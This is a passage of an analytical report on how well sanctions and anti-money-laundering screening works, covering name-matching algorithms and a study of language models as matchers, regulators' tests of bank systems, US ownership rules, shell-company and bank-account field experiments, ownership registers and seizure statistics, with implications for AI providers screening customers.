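Suppose the list contains "NPC International", which has 17 characters including the space. Replacing the P with a V gives "NVC International", a different company. The edit distance is 1, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 1/17) = 94. The listed company itself might apply as "N.P.C. Int'l". Adding the full stops takes three insertions and shortening "International" takes nine more edits, so the distance is 12 and the similarity is only 29. With a threshold of 85, the software would flag NVC International but not the listed company.

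Allen and Hatfield (2025) used these three names in a test at the US Federal Reserve Board, reported in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They also tried normalising the text first, which means converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and expanding common abbreviations. "N.P.C. Int'l" then becomes "npc international" and scores 100. NVC still scores 94, so the false alert remains. Normalising also introduces errors, because "St.", for example, can mean "street" or "saint".

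Jaro-Winkler similarity depends on how many characters two names share and how many of those are out of order, with extra credit for an identical beginning. It gives "Mellat" and "Mellot" a score of 93, while edit distance gives them 83, so a bank with a threshold of 90 would get an alert only under Jaro-Winkler. Token methods split names into words. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before measuring edit distance, so "Bank Havin Limited" matches "Havin Bank Limited" perfectly. Token set first separates out the words that both names contain, and gives a perfect score when every word of a short name appears in a longer one. This helps when a customer leaves out a word, but it also produces false alerts for short, common names.

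Phonetic methods turn each name into a code for its sound, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" match. OpenSanctions runs an open database of sanctioned parties and publishes matching software. It adopted the phonetic method Metaphone because it was more precise for non-English names, according to *Announcing the logic-v1 scoring mechanism* (2023). Many systems combine methods. The US Treasury's search tool, for example, uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic method.

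The threshold can also apply to a total score that includes other details. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, report that Dutch banks commonly give the name 70 percent of the weight and the date and place of birth 15 percent each. If a bank used those weights with a threshold of 87.5, a listed man could get through under his exact name by giving a false date of birth, since his total would be 85.

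### Language models against older methods

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models could do better. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses in ten countries from the Treasury's sanctions lists, and paired each of these 689 originals with four other strings:

- an identical copy
- the same name or address written differently, such as "ABC Int'l Limited" for "ABC International Ltd."
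- a lookalike that belongs to somebody else, such as "A&C International LLC"
- an unrelated name or address

This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and lookalikes in small batches, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight other language models then rated each pair from 0 to 100. They were a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families.

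Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models found as many matches and cut false positives by 80 percent. The 11 percent gain is relative, so if the conventional method had found 80 of 100 true matches, the language models would have found about 89. That conventional method used normalised text and switched between several algorithms depending on string length. The gain in matches was 40 percent over the average of four standard methods on raw text, so ordinary cleaning and a better choice of algorithm had already closed much of the gap.

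The older methods gave rewordings and lookalikes similar scores on average, so a higher threshold removed true matches along with the false ones. Moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference to the language models' results, because the models mostly scored lookalikes below 10 and rewordings above 90.

The language models were far slower. The larger ones took an average of three minutes to compare 400 pairs, or 0.45 seconds a pair, while the conventional algorithms took about seven milliseconds for all 400. That is a ratio of roughly 25,000 to one. Allen and Hatfield proposed a tiered system, or cascade, to reduce the delay:

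1. If the strings are identical, the system scores the pair 100.
2. Otherwise it calculates a conventional score. Below 45 it treats the pair as different, and above 98 as the same.
3. It sends only the pairs in between to a language model.

The cascade cut the average time by 45 percent, to 99 seconds, and using only the fastest of the larger models halved that, with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 by looking at how scores related to outcomes, so the same limits may work less well on new names. Speed matters less to an AI company opening an account than to a bank processing payments. If a conventional filter left 20 possible matches for each applicant, a language model could check them one after another in nine seconds, even without a cascade.

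The accuracy figures are harder to apply to real screening. Allen and Hatfield compared strings in pairs, whereas a real system compares each customer with a whole list. With 10,000 entries on the list, an error rate of one in 10,000 comparisons would produce an average of one false alert per customer. Half of the test pairs were also true matches, a far higher share than in any real customer base, so the precision measured in the test is a poor guide to precision in use. The relative cut in false positives is more likely to hold in real use, although half of the non-matching pairs were deliberate lookalikes, which will be less common among real customers.

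GPT-4o's rewordings are mostly abbreviations and changes of format, which may be especially easy for another language model to recognise. Somebody trying to avoid a match would have reason to choose harder ones. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the Treasury's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. They also chose countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, so that they could review the results themselves. That choice excluded countries whose main language is Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, the most common original languages on the lists. For an AI company worried about Chinese laboratories, this exclusion is the most important gap in the study.

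*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) partly fills that gap with real records in several scripts. The dataset contains 756,000 pairs of records that analysts had marked as the same or different, drawn from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. A rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent and the best language models 98 to 99 percent. The rules tended to match too many pairs, while the language models' remaining errors were concentrated in transliterated names. According to *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), the models also tended to treat small discrepancies, such as a date off by one, as evidence that two records belonged to different people.

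### When better detection means more false alerts

Kim and Yang's experiment had a less favourable result. They invented 500 bank customers. Fifty had details identical to entries on sanctions lists. The other 450 were innocent, but 100 of them had details closely resembling those entries. The baseline program used edit distance, with fixed weights for the name and other details. Kim and Yang then used natural language processing, a family of methods for analysing text, to set the weights from the data.

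| | Fixed weights | Weights set by language processing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned customers missed | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 161 of 450 | 261 of 450 |
| False alerts in total | 4,618 | 13,336 |

Catching six more sanctioned customers meant flagging 100 more innocent ones, or about 17 for each additional sanctioned customer caught. Kim and Yang consider this worthwhile because a bank that serves a sanctioned party risks heavy fines and could even lose its licence.

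The two studies used language technology for different tasks, which probably explains why only one found a trade-off. Kim and Yang's program still compared names by edit distance, and its new weights pushed more customers of every kind over the threshold. Allen and Hatfield used models to assess whether two names referred to the same organisation, so the score of a reworded name could rise without also raising the score of a name that only looked similar.

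Kim and Yang's pilot suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. On 350 of the customers, they tested a version based on cosine similarity, which compares the overall make-up of two texts instead of counting edits. It missed five of the 35 sanctioned customers and flagged no innocent ones. The edit-distance baseline also missed five, but it flagged 149 innocent customers. Kim and Yang rejected the cosine version because of its misses, and it also recognised fewer of the listed aliases, but an AI company with millions of harmless users might reasonably prefer it.

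Their program missed six customers whose details matched the list exactly, but it was a simplified prototype, and a commercial system should not make that mistake. It also flagged most of the innocent organisations, for which it had only a name and a country, but few of the innocent individuals, for whom it had a date and place of birth. This second result is more instructive, because an AI company that knows a customer only by a name, an email address and a payment card would have similar trouble telling namesakes apart.

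### Names in different writing systems

Transliteration can produce several spellings of one person's name, and it can make different people's names look identical. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* explains that Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten. Anyone who writes such a name in Latin letters has to supply the vowels, and two clerks may choose different ones. Different Chinese characters can have the same spelling in pinyin, the standard way to write Chinese in Latin letters. Variant spellings cause false negatives and shared spellings cause false positives, so no single matching threshold can fix both problems.

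OpenSanctions first tried to choose one correct form for each name, but gave up and now treats several forms as equally valid. People also change their names when they move. The organisation gives the example of a man who appears in different records as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller. A fuzzy matcher might connect the first two, but is unlikely to match the third unless the list includes it as an alias.

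Company names also include legal forms, which some records translate and others leave in the original language. Generic words like these can make different names look similar. By edit distance, "Sparkles Business Corporation" and "Sporks Business Corporation" are 90 percent alike. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) describes newer software that recognises "Business Corporation" as generic and compares mainly the distinctive words, which lowers the score to 50 percent. The software also transliterates names only where the conversion is reliable, because transliterating some scripts lost too much precision.

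Some failures to match names across scripts come more from the threshold than from the matcher. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* cites work by Gopal and colleagues on Indian scripts, in which models recognised far fewer pairs of names as the same person but still scored true pairs well above false ones. A separate threshold for each script would have recovered many of the missed matches. An AI provider could avoid part of the problem by asking a Chinese company for its name in Chinese characters and its registration number. OpenSanctions' software can already match some company numbers. Matching by number works when the listed company itself applies, but a subsidiary has its own number.

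### Regulators' tests of banks' systems

Several financial regulators have tested the software banks use, with each bank's own settings but without real customers. They supply names from the sanctions lists, some exactly as listed and some with small changes, and count how many produce an alert. Norway's regulator explains in *Rapport fra tematilsyn om sanksjonsscreening* (2023) that it includes changed names because listed people will presumably avoid using their details as they appear on the list.

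The Swedish test is the most detailed. Finansinspektionen's *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024) covers 19 banks, which ran 5,000 names from the UN and EU lists through 21 customer-screening systems. The Norwegian regulator tested 20 banks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and reported results for the most widely used system separately.

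| Test of customer screening | Exact names found | Altered names found | Range for altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finansinspektionen, Sweden | 86.3% | 63.9% | 5.0–96.1% |
| Finanstilsynet, Norway, most-used system | 84.9% | 37.6% | 36.8–41.7% |
| Finanstilsynet, Norway, other systems | 85.3% | 67.4% | 38.3–92.5% |

A few poor systems pull the Swedish averages down. The median system found 99.3 percent of the exact names and 73.4 percent of the altered ones. Four of the weakest banks used the same product, and they objected that the test file did not separate first names from last names as their system required. Larger banks generally did better. Weighting the results by each bank's number of customers raises detection of altered names to 74.2 percent. Finansinspektionen also gives an international average of 89.5 percent for 75 institutions, but these institutions subscribe to a service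 that continuously tests their systems, so their systems are probably better than most.

The Swedish banks also screened 200 names that were on no sanctions list, and wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of them on average. One bank flagged 51.5 percent because it was checking additional lists, and without that bank the average would be about 2.5 percent. That is still 25 times the false-positive rate of 0.1 percent assumed in the earlier example of an AI provider with 10 million customers. At 2.5 percent, the provider would have about 250,000 false alerts to review instead of 10,000. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy about 25 employees for a year. The sample is small, but 0.1 percent looks like an ambitious target for software with banks' usual settings.

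Newer tests show the same weakness. In Finland, FIN-FSA's *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026) found that most of 17 firms detected exact names well, but only seven did well on altered names when screening customers. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, gives success rates of 90 percent for exact names and 75 percent for variants. It describes these rates as the share of alerts that identified the right party, so they may not measure recall.

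Many of the faults the FCA describes have little to do with sophisticated evasion. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. In others, a title such as "Dr" lowered the score below the threshold, or a long name exceeded the character limit and failed without an alert. A firm can fix these faults once it knows about them. AML Analytics' *The regulatory case for repeat Thematic Reviews* reports that in one European country, detection of altered names rose from 64 percent in 2022 to 90 percent in 2025. AML Analytics sells these tests, and firms that expect to be tested again can tune their software to the kinds of alteration the tests use. Still, the improvement makes it plausible that an AI company starting now could do better than the Swedish average.

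### From matching names to stopping customers

All these detection rates measure only the matching factor in the catch-rate product. The testers take their names from the lists, so list coverage is 100 percent. They make the variants by changing a few characters of a listed name, so every test customer is also traceable. A dangerous person who is on no list could appear in such a test only among the harmless names, where not flagging him would count as a correct result.

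The test also leaves out listed people who use somebody else's passport. Kim and Yang mention Sally-Anne Jones, a British recruiter for Islamic State who also called herself Sakina Hussain. The two names are too different for a similarity score to connect them, so software can find her under the second only because investigators discovered the alias and added it to her entry.

The tests also don't measure what staff do after an alert. The FCA describes analysts at one bank who skipped mandatory checks because they were under pressure to meet internal targets. It also reports that 95 percent of firms that repeatedly screen their customers had found no true match among them since 2022. Listed people may be avoiding these firms or getting past their screening, or they may be too few to turn up at most firms.

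The test results can replace the 90 percent assumed earlier for matching, while the other three illustrative figures stay the same. If every traceable customer altered his name slightly, a provider using Norway's most-used system would stop about 5 of 100 dangerous customers. It would stop about 9 with the average Swedish system and about 13 with the best one.

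## Hidden owners: field experiments and company registers

Name-matching software can check only the names a customer supplies. A sanctioned businessman who buys through a new company supplies a name that resembles nothing on any list, even though the law may restrict the company as strictly as it restricts him. To catch him, a provider has to find out who owns the company. Researchers have tested how often company-formation agents and banks try to do this.

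### Companies restricted without being listed

The US Treasury's 50 percent rule extends sanctions to any company if people or companies on the sanctions list together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. The Treasury doesn't have to name the company and may not know it exists. Anyone who deals with it still breaks the law, because civil liability doesn't depend on what the seller knew or intended, as JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains.

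| Who owns what | Result |
|---|---|
| Two listed people hold 30% and 25% of a company | Blocked, since together they hold 55% |
| One listed person holds 49%, and unlisted people hold the rest | Not blocked |
| A listed person holds 50% of company A, which holds 50% of company B | Both blocked |
| A listed person holds 25% of A and 25% of B, which each hold 50% of company C | None blocked |

The third case comes from guidance by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions. The fourth also comes from OFAC, as repeated by the Sanctions Association. In both, the listed person has a 25 percent financial interest in the company at the bottom, but only one of those companies is blocked. The outcome depends on whether the companies above it are blocked, because once company A is blocked, its whole stake in B counts as a blocked holding. After five links of 50 percent each, the listed person's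 interest is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and the last company is still blocked. Screening software therefore has to start from the listed owner and settle each company's status before moving to the next, rather than multiply the percentages.

A listed owner can avoid the rule by selling shares. If he holds 60 percent of a company and sells 11 percent of it to a business partner, the company is no longer automatically blocked, provided the sale is genuine. He can sell far more and still keep control. Suppose he keeps 20 percent of the shares, each carrying ten votes, while everyone else's carry one. He then has 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 percent, and can choose the directors. A contract, a large loan or a few obedient directors can give him the same power even if he owns no shares.

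The law firm Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the rule as a bright line that OFAC has historically applied to nominal ownership, not control. Control still matters in one respect, because OFAC warns that Americans generally may not sign a contract with a listed person, even one acting for an unblocked company he runs. An AI provider might therefore be allowed to serve such a company but not to sign a contract with its listed chief executive.

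Anthropic's ban applies to companies in which owners from an unsupported region hold more than 50 percent, whereas the Treasury's rule applies at 50 percent or more. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a European company would therefore fall outside Anthropic's ban, but the Treasury's rule would block it if the Chinese partner were on the sanctions list.

The Commerce Department had no equivalent for its export-control lists until September 2025, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions of the Entity List and a list of military end users to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, again counting indirect holdings and adding separate stakes together. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's Cleary Trade Watch, one purpose was to spare officials from finding and listing each affiliate,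 leaving that work to exporters.

In some ways the rule was stricter than the Treasury's. If a company on the military list held 45 percent of a customer and a company on the Entity List held 10 percent, the stricter of the two owners' restrictions applied to the customer, even if they were the 10 percent owner's. A significant minority stake or a shared board member became a red flag. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of its stake had to resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence.

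The rule was in force for six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it for a year. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Until then, a Singapore subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically restricted. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips instead depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

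As with Anthropic's ban, the wider coverage of an ownership rule helps only if the provider can trace the owner.

### Buying a shell company by email

A shell company has no business of its own but can hold bank accounts and property. Anyone can buy one online within days, for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Under international standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the firm selling the company should establish who the real owner is.

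Three political scientists tested whether such firms do. As Findley, Nielson and Sharman recount in *Global Shell Games*, researchers posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company for confidentiality, lower taxes and limited liability. They sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 formation firms in 182 countries, and asked each firm what a company would cost and which identity documents it needed. They assigned the customers' profiles and some of the wording at random, so that any difference in the answers would come from those features:

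- The low-risk customer came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. The researchers called these countries "Norstralia".
- The corruption-risk customer came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement.
- The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.
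- Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

The standard called for certified identity documents, such as a notarised copy of a passport. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent would go ahead without certified documents, including 22 percent that wanted no identification at all. Counts from this round in Findley, Gullo and colleagues' *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) imply that about 25 percent asked for certified documents and 27 percent refused the business. About 30 percent of the firms willing to sell would therefore have sold to somebody they could not identify.

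The customer's profile made less difference than it should have. The table's figures cover firms outside the United States and come from *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary for the research network EGAP.

| Share of enquiries | Low risk | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
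| Asked for uncertified identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Offered a company without identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Firms offered an anonymous company more than a third less often when the customer showed signs of links to terrorism, mostly because fewer firms replied. Signs of corruption didn't reduce offers. The firms that did reply asked for certified documents at similar rates: 34 percent asked the low-risk customer, 33 percent asked the corruption-risk customer, and 37 percent asked the terrorism-risk customer.

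A person who wants an anonymous company can also keep writing to more firms. If each enquiry with the terrorism profile has an independent 5.4 percent chance of success, 20 enquiries give a 67 percent chance of at least one offer, and 50 give a 94 percent chance. The problem of repeated tries is extreme here because thousands of firms sell the same product and email is free.

Telling firms about the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties. The exception was in the United States, where a reminder that the tax authority enforced disclosure reduced offers of anonymity. More than three-quarters of American firms never replied, but 41.5 percent of those that did asked for no identification, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms contacted met the full standard. Offering extra money made firms outside the United States less likely to ask for certified documents.

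*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in tax havens, which had the worst reputation, did best. They asked for certified documents in answer to 36.5 percent of enquiries, compared with 13.8 percent for firms in the OECD's mostly rich member countries and 9.6 percent in developing countries. Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens had come under heavy foreign pressure and depended on the trade, so they could not risk being put on the FATF's blacklist. If so, enforcement made the difference, since rich countries had the same standards and more money to apply them.

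The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. Firms offered an anonymous company in response to 10 percent of enquiries, up from 8.7 percent, and asked for certified documents in response to 5.6 percent, down from 9.7 percent. Findley and colleagues caution that the two pools of firms differed, so the decline may not be real. An improvement large enough to matter would probably still have shown up.

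### Opening a bank account for one

Banks have more to lose than formation agents because regulators inspect them and have fined some billions of dollars. For their next experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, set up real companies and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. They wrote to each bank three times, at least three months apart, for a total of 15,563 enquiries. They also approached about 7,000 intermediary firms that arrange such accounts.

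This time the main sign of risk was where the company was registered. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from Britain, the United States, two offshore centres (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles) and two countries with a reputation for corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh). A trust and a half-formed company in Pakistan represented terrorism risk. Half of the emails also included extra wording, such as a reference to the legal standards or a statement that the owner insisted on keeping his identity secret. The stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, chosen at random.

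Banks replied to only 22.7 percent of the enquiries. They ignored or refused enquiries more often when these involved Pakistani entities or a demand for secrecy, but the other signs of risk changed little. When banks reacted to risk, they tended to turn the customer away, and they did not ask more questions of those they were willing to take. This is the opposite of the "risk-based approach" in the international rules, which calls for closer examination of riskier customers. The customer's turnover made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly overlook danger to earn larger fees.

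The researchers' explanation is that large organisations follow standard procedures. A bank writes them so that thousands of employees will act alike, which leaves little room for judgement about the customer. Their 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk. The published version, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking Bad?* (2025), describes banks as moderately responsive, with detectable but small effects on both account offers and checks. The later wording seems safer to rely on.

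The most useful finding for an AI provider is that about a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents did not specify the owner's. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but didn't own them, so an assistant's passport would apparently have been enough. This gap is serious because a professional stand-in, called a nominee, may represent a company, and even a perfect check of the nominee's passport would not identify the owner. One nominee may be the director of hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who controls them. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report (Nielson and Sharman 2022), examines how criminals use nominees to hide.

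An inspection by Britain's financial regulator found in 2011 that a third of banks had not established the real owner of corporate accounts, even where the risk of money laundering was very high, according to *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020). This suggests that the problem is not limited to first replies to an email.

### From an emailed offer to an open account

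The email results don't show whether a bank would open an account, because it may ask for more documents later or its compliance department may reject the application. There is some evidence that firms selling shell companies stick to their first answer. Allred and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which Sharman followed the process to the last step with 45 formation firms and bought companies in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the firms changed its demands. Banks have more stages of approval, so they may not be as consistent. The researchers planned to test this by opening some accounts, moving money between them, and sending a former investigator of white-collar crime to apply in person in seven financial centres.

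Unanswered emails are also hard to interpret, because a firm that ignores one may be quietly refusing a suspicious customer. To check this, the researchers sent banks a plain question about international customers. About 75 percent did not answer, close to the 77 percent of enquiries that went unanswered in the experiment itself. They then telephoned a sample of 95 silent banks and could not reach most of them. Fewer than 5 percent of the formation firms that had never replied answered a harmless follow-up. Most unanswered emails are therefore not evidence of screening, although the additional ones under the terrorism profile probably are.

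The experiments measure only whether a business asks for the right document, not whether it would spot a forged one or a nominee who claimed to be the owner, and none of the test customers was on a sanctions list. These limits make the firms' screening look better than it is. A real criminal can also ask around for a lenient seller instead of writing to firms at random. However, some firms that offered an anonymous company might have become suspicious when the money arrived.

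### Registers of owners

Where a government keeps a register of beneficial owners, a provider could look up the owner instead of relying on the customer's answer, but the register can be incomplete, wrong or closed to the provider.

Company registers omit some owners by design. They commonly record only people who hold more than about 25 percent of a company or control it in some other way. If three sanctioned partners hold 20 percent each, the Treasury's rule blocks the company because together they own 60 percent, but none of them reaches the register's threshold. Unless one of them also counts as controlling the company, a provider could search a complete and truthful register and find no sanctioned owner.

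A register's accuracy depends on whether anyone verifies the entries. Britain opened its register to the public in 2016 and for years accepted whatever companies declared. Findley and colleagues found a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. These entries did little harm because nobody would believe them, but a plausible false name looks like any other entry. Britain began to require identity verification for directors and owners in November 2025, which should remove the invented people. A nominee with a genuine passport can still pass, because verifying someone's identity doesn't prove that they own the company.

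The FATF's own evaluations suggest that few countries have solved this. Allred and colleagues compiled countries' older ratings on the FATF's recommendation that authorities be able to find the owner of any company. Of 160 countries, six were fully compliant, 20 largely compliant, 85 partially compliant and 49 non-compliant. The ratings explained less than 4 percent of the variation in whether formation firms asked for proper identification. Later evaluations also judged results, and in 2022 the FATF reported that only about a tenth of the countries it had assessed were effective at preventing the misuse of companies.

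Governments have since narrowed two of the most important registers. The American one was meant to cover most small companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Now only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must report their owners, and even they need not report American owners. A criminal can avoid that duty by forming a company in Delaware instead. Even the original register would have been little use to an AI provider, because Congress had limited access to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks and similar institutions.

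In the European Union, the problem is getting access to the registers. A 2018 law opened member states' registers to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as a disproportionate interference with privacy, and several countries closed their registers within days. A 2024 directive restores access for people who can show a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering and related crimes, including journalists and campaign groups. Banks keep access for their customer checks. An AI company trying to keep out a foreign military supplier does not fit easily into any of these groups, and applying to a national registry would probably take longer than it takes a customer to open an account.

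Supporters of registers reply that blocking customers was never their main purpose. An investigator who already suspects a company needs a name to pursue, and Zimmerman notes that the lack of one often creates insurmountable obstacles for the police. A register can also show which other companies the same person owns. In the best-known example, *Le Monde* and its partners copied Luxembourg's public register in 2021, searched it by owner, and reported links between companies there and people suspected of organised crime. The data was useful without a screening system having to stop those people, and despite the register's many gaps. Such investigations depend on access to the register, and the court's 2022 ruling concerned this same one.

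This argument is persuasive for investigations, but ownership data doesn't raise the share of dangerous customers that a provider turns away, because it helps only once somebody has a reason to look. An AI provider that discovers one fraudulent company account could use the data to find the customer's other companies and close their accounts too.

### Customers who sign up online in minutes

Some of the experimental findings do not carry over to an AI provider with an online form. The provider can set the form to require an uploaded document before the customer continues. The finding that 22 percent of formation firms asked for nothing therefore does not predict what would happen at a provider that has decided to ask, though it is a fair warning for one that leaves the decision to its sales staff or resellers. The formation firms also showed their caution towards the terrorism profile mostly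 by not replying. An automated sign-up replies to everyone, which removes that obstacle unless the provider programs a delay or a refusal to replace it.

The finding about scripts should apply almost entirely to automated sign-up, which is itself a script. It will treat a Pakistani trust and a New Zealand consultancy alike unless someone has written a rule to distinguish them. The problem of nominees also applies, because the person who fills in the form is often an employee or agent, and checking that person's face and passport doesn't identify the owner. Tracing the owner through several holding companies is hard in minutes, particularly when a register is closed or the company is a week old. A provider could open a small account at once and require proof of ownership before the customer buys in volume, but a customer with many small accounts might never have to provide it.

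Unlike banks, AI providers have no general duty to find out who owns their customers, although they are liable if they serve a blocked company. The results from tax havens suggest that a written standard achieves little until it is enforced, so the effectiveness of a voluntary rule such as Anthropic's will depend on how much effort the company puts into it.

Suppose, in the earlier formula, that every listed customer applies through a shell company with a clean name. If the provider never asks who owns the company, traceability is zero and it stops nobody. If it asks as the banks did, about two-thirds of customers have to identify the real owner. If half of those name a nominee instead, traceability is about 33 percent. With the earlier illustrative figures for the other three factors, the provider then stops 8 of 100 dangerous customers. Asking every customer for the owner's documents, and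 never accepting an agent's, would raise that to 12. Stopping more would require detecting the nominees or using a longer list.

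## The record of anti-money-laundering controls

The shell-company experiments tested one step of customer checking. The full system of identity checks, screening, monitoring and reporting has developed over decades. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since 1972, and the FATF has set international standards since soon after its founding in 1989. Yet governments have collected little evidence on whether these controls together keep criminal money out of banks. The most quoted figure, the share of criminal money that governments seize, is a poor measure of customer checks.

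### How much criminal money governments seize

Critics usually cite one of three estimates. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, gives 0.2 percent. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) gives 1.1 percent, and *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives 0.1 percent.

| Estimate | Money taken from criminals | Compared with | Share |
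|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | $3.1 billion seized, around 2010 | $1.6 trillion laundered worldwide | 0.2% |
| Europol | €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated a year, 2010–14 | €110 billion earned in EU illicit markets | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| Pol | $3 billion a year | $3 trillion of criminal funds worldwide | 0.1% |

Nobody counts laundered money directly, so Pietschmann and Walker pooled earlier studies. Their best estimate was that 2.7 percent of world output was laundered in 2009, with a range from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion. For seizures they used US State Department data, which showed $3.1 billion seized in 38 of 62 countries, more than 80 percent of it in North America. That is between 0.13 and 0.26 percent of the money laundered. The seizure figure may be less reliable than the laundering estimate, because a country with poor records adds little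 to it while its criminals' income still counts toward the estimate. But even if governments outside North America had seized ten times as much as the data show, the worldwide share would be only about 0.5 percent.

Europol surveyed the asset recovery offices of the EU's 28 members, and 21 offices supplied figures for frozen assets. Europol left out each year's highest and lowest figures, averaged the rest, and got €96.3 million per country, or 0.018 percent of GDP. Applying that percentage to the whole EU gave €2.4 billion a year. The €110 billion figure came from the research centre Transcrime.

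Leaving out the highest figure removes most of the money here, although it makes sense for describing a typical country. That figure was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion each year, so every year one office reported freezing more than Europol's total for the entire EU. Adding back the average, €6.5 billion, would raise the frozen share from about 2 percent to about 8 percent, unless the office had made a mistake. Transcrime's estimate of €110 billion is 0.9 percent of the EU's GDP, whereas Pietschmann and Walker put criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world output. Using their percentage would instead lower Europol's frozen share to about 0.5 percent. Europol warns that many estimates of criminal income are "mythical numbers", but the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) was still quoting a confiscation rate of about 2 percent.

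*The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pol's calculation with approval. The calculation may rest largely on an updated version of the UN report's evidence, since Pol's $3 billion is close to the report's seizure figure and $3 trillion is roughly 3.6 percent of world output in the late 2010s. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings not definitive.

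Even if all three estimates are badly wrong, governments take only a small part of criminal income. They do far better with drugs. Pietschmann and Walker report that authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, and they ask whether launderers are much smarter than traffickers or whether something is wrong with the controls. Part of the answer may be that cocaine is illegal wherever police find it, but someone has to prove where money came from to show that it is criminal.

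The seizure rate is a poor measure of how well banks check their customers. A bank that turns a launderer away holds none of his money for the police to seize, so perfect screening would produce a seizure rate of zero at banks. If a bank accepts him, a seizure requires the bank to report him, the police to investigate and a court to agree. A low rate could come from a failure at any of these steps.

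### What becomes of the banks' reports

Banks and other American businesses send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They file a currency transaction report automatically for cash above $10,000 in a day, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) when somebody judges that a transaction looks wrong. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million SARs that year.

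The most informative figures on how these reports are used come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in 2025, at least one report existed on the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent of cases began with a report, which was a SAR about nine times in ten. Investigators therefore use the reports mostly to build cases against people they have found in other ways. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting rules, notes that the share of cases starting from a report has fallen four years in a row.

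The FBI links suspicious activity reports (SARs) to 47.6 percent of active investigations in its organised drug crime programme, 38.8 percent in complex financial crime and 15.1 percent in international terrorism. But in the five programmes for which FinCEN gives figures, only about 20,000 SARs named an FBI suspect, roughly 0.4 percent of the SARs filed that year. The share of SARs that are useful must be higher, since other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later.

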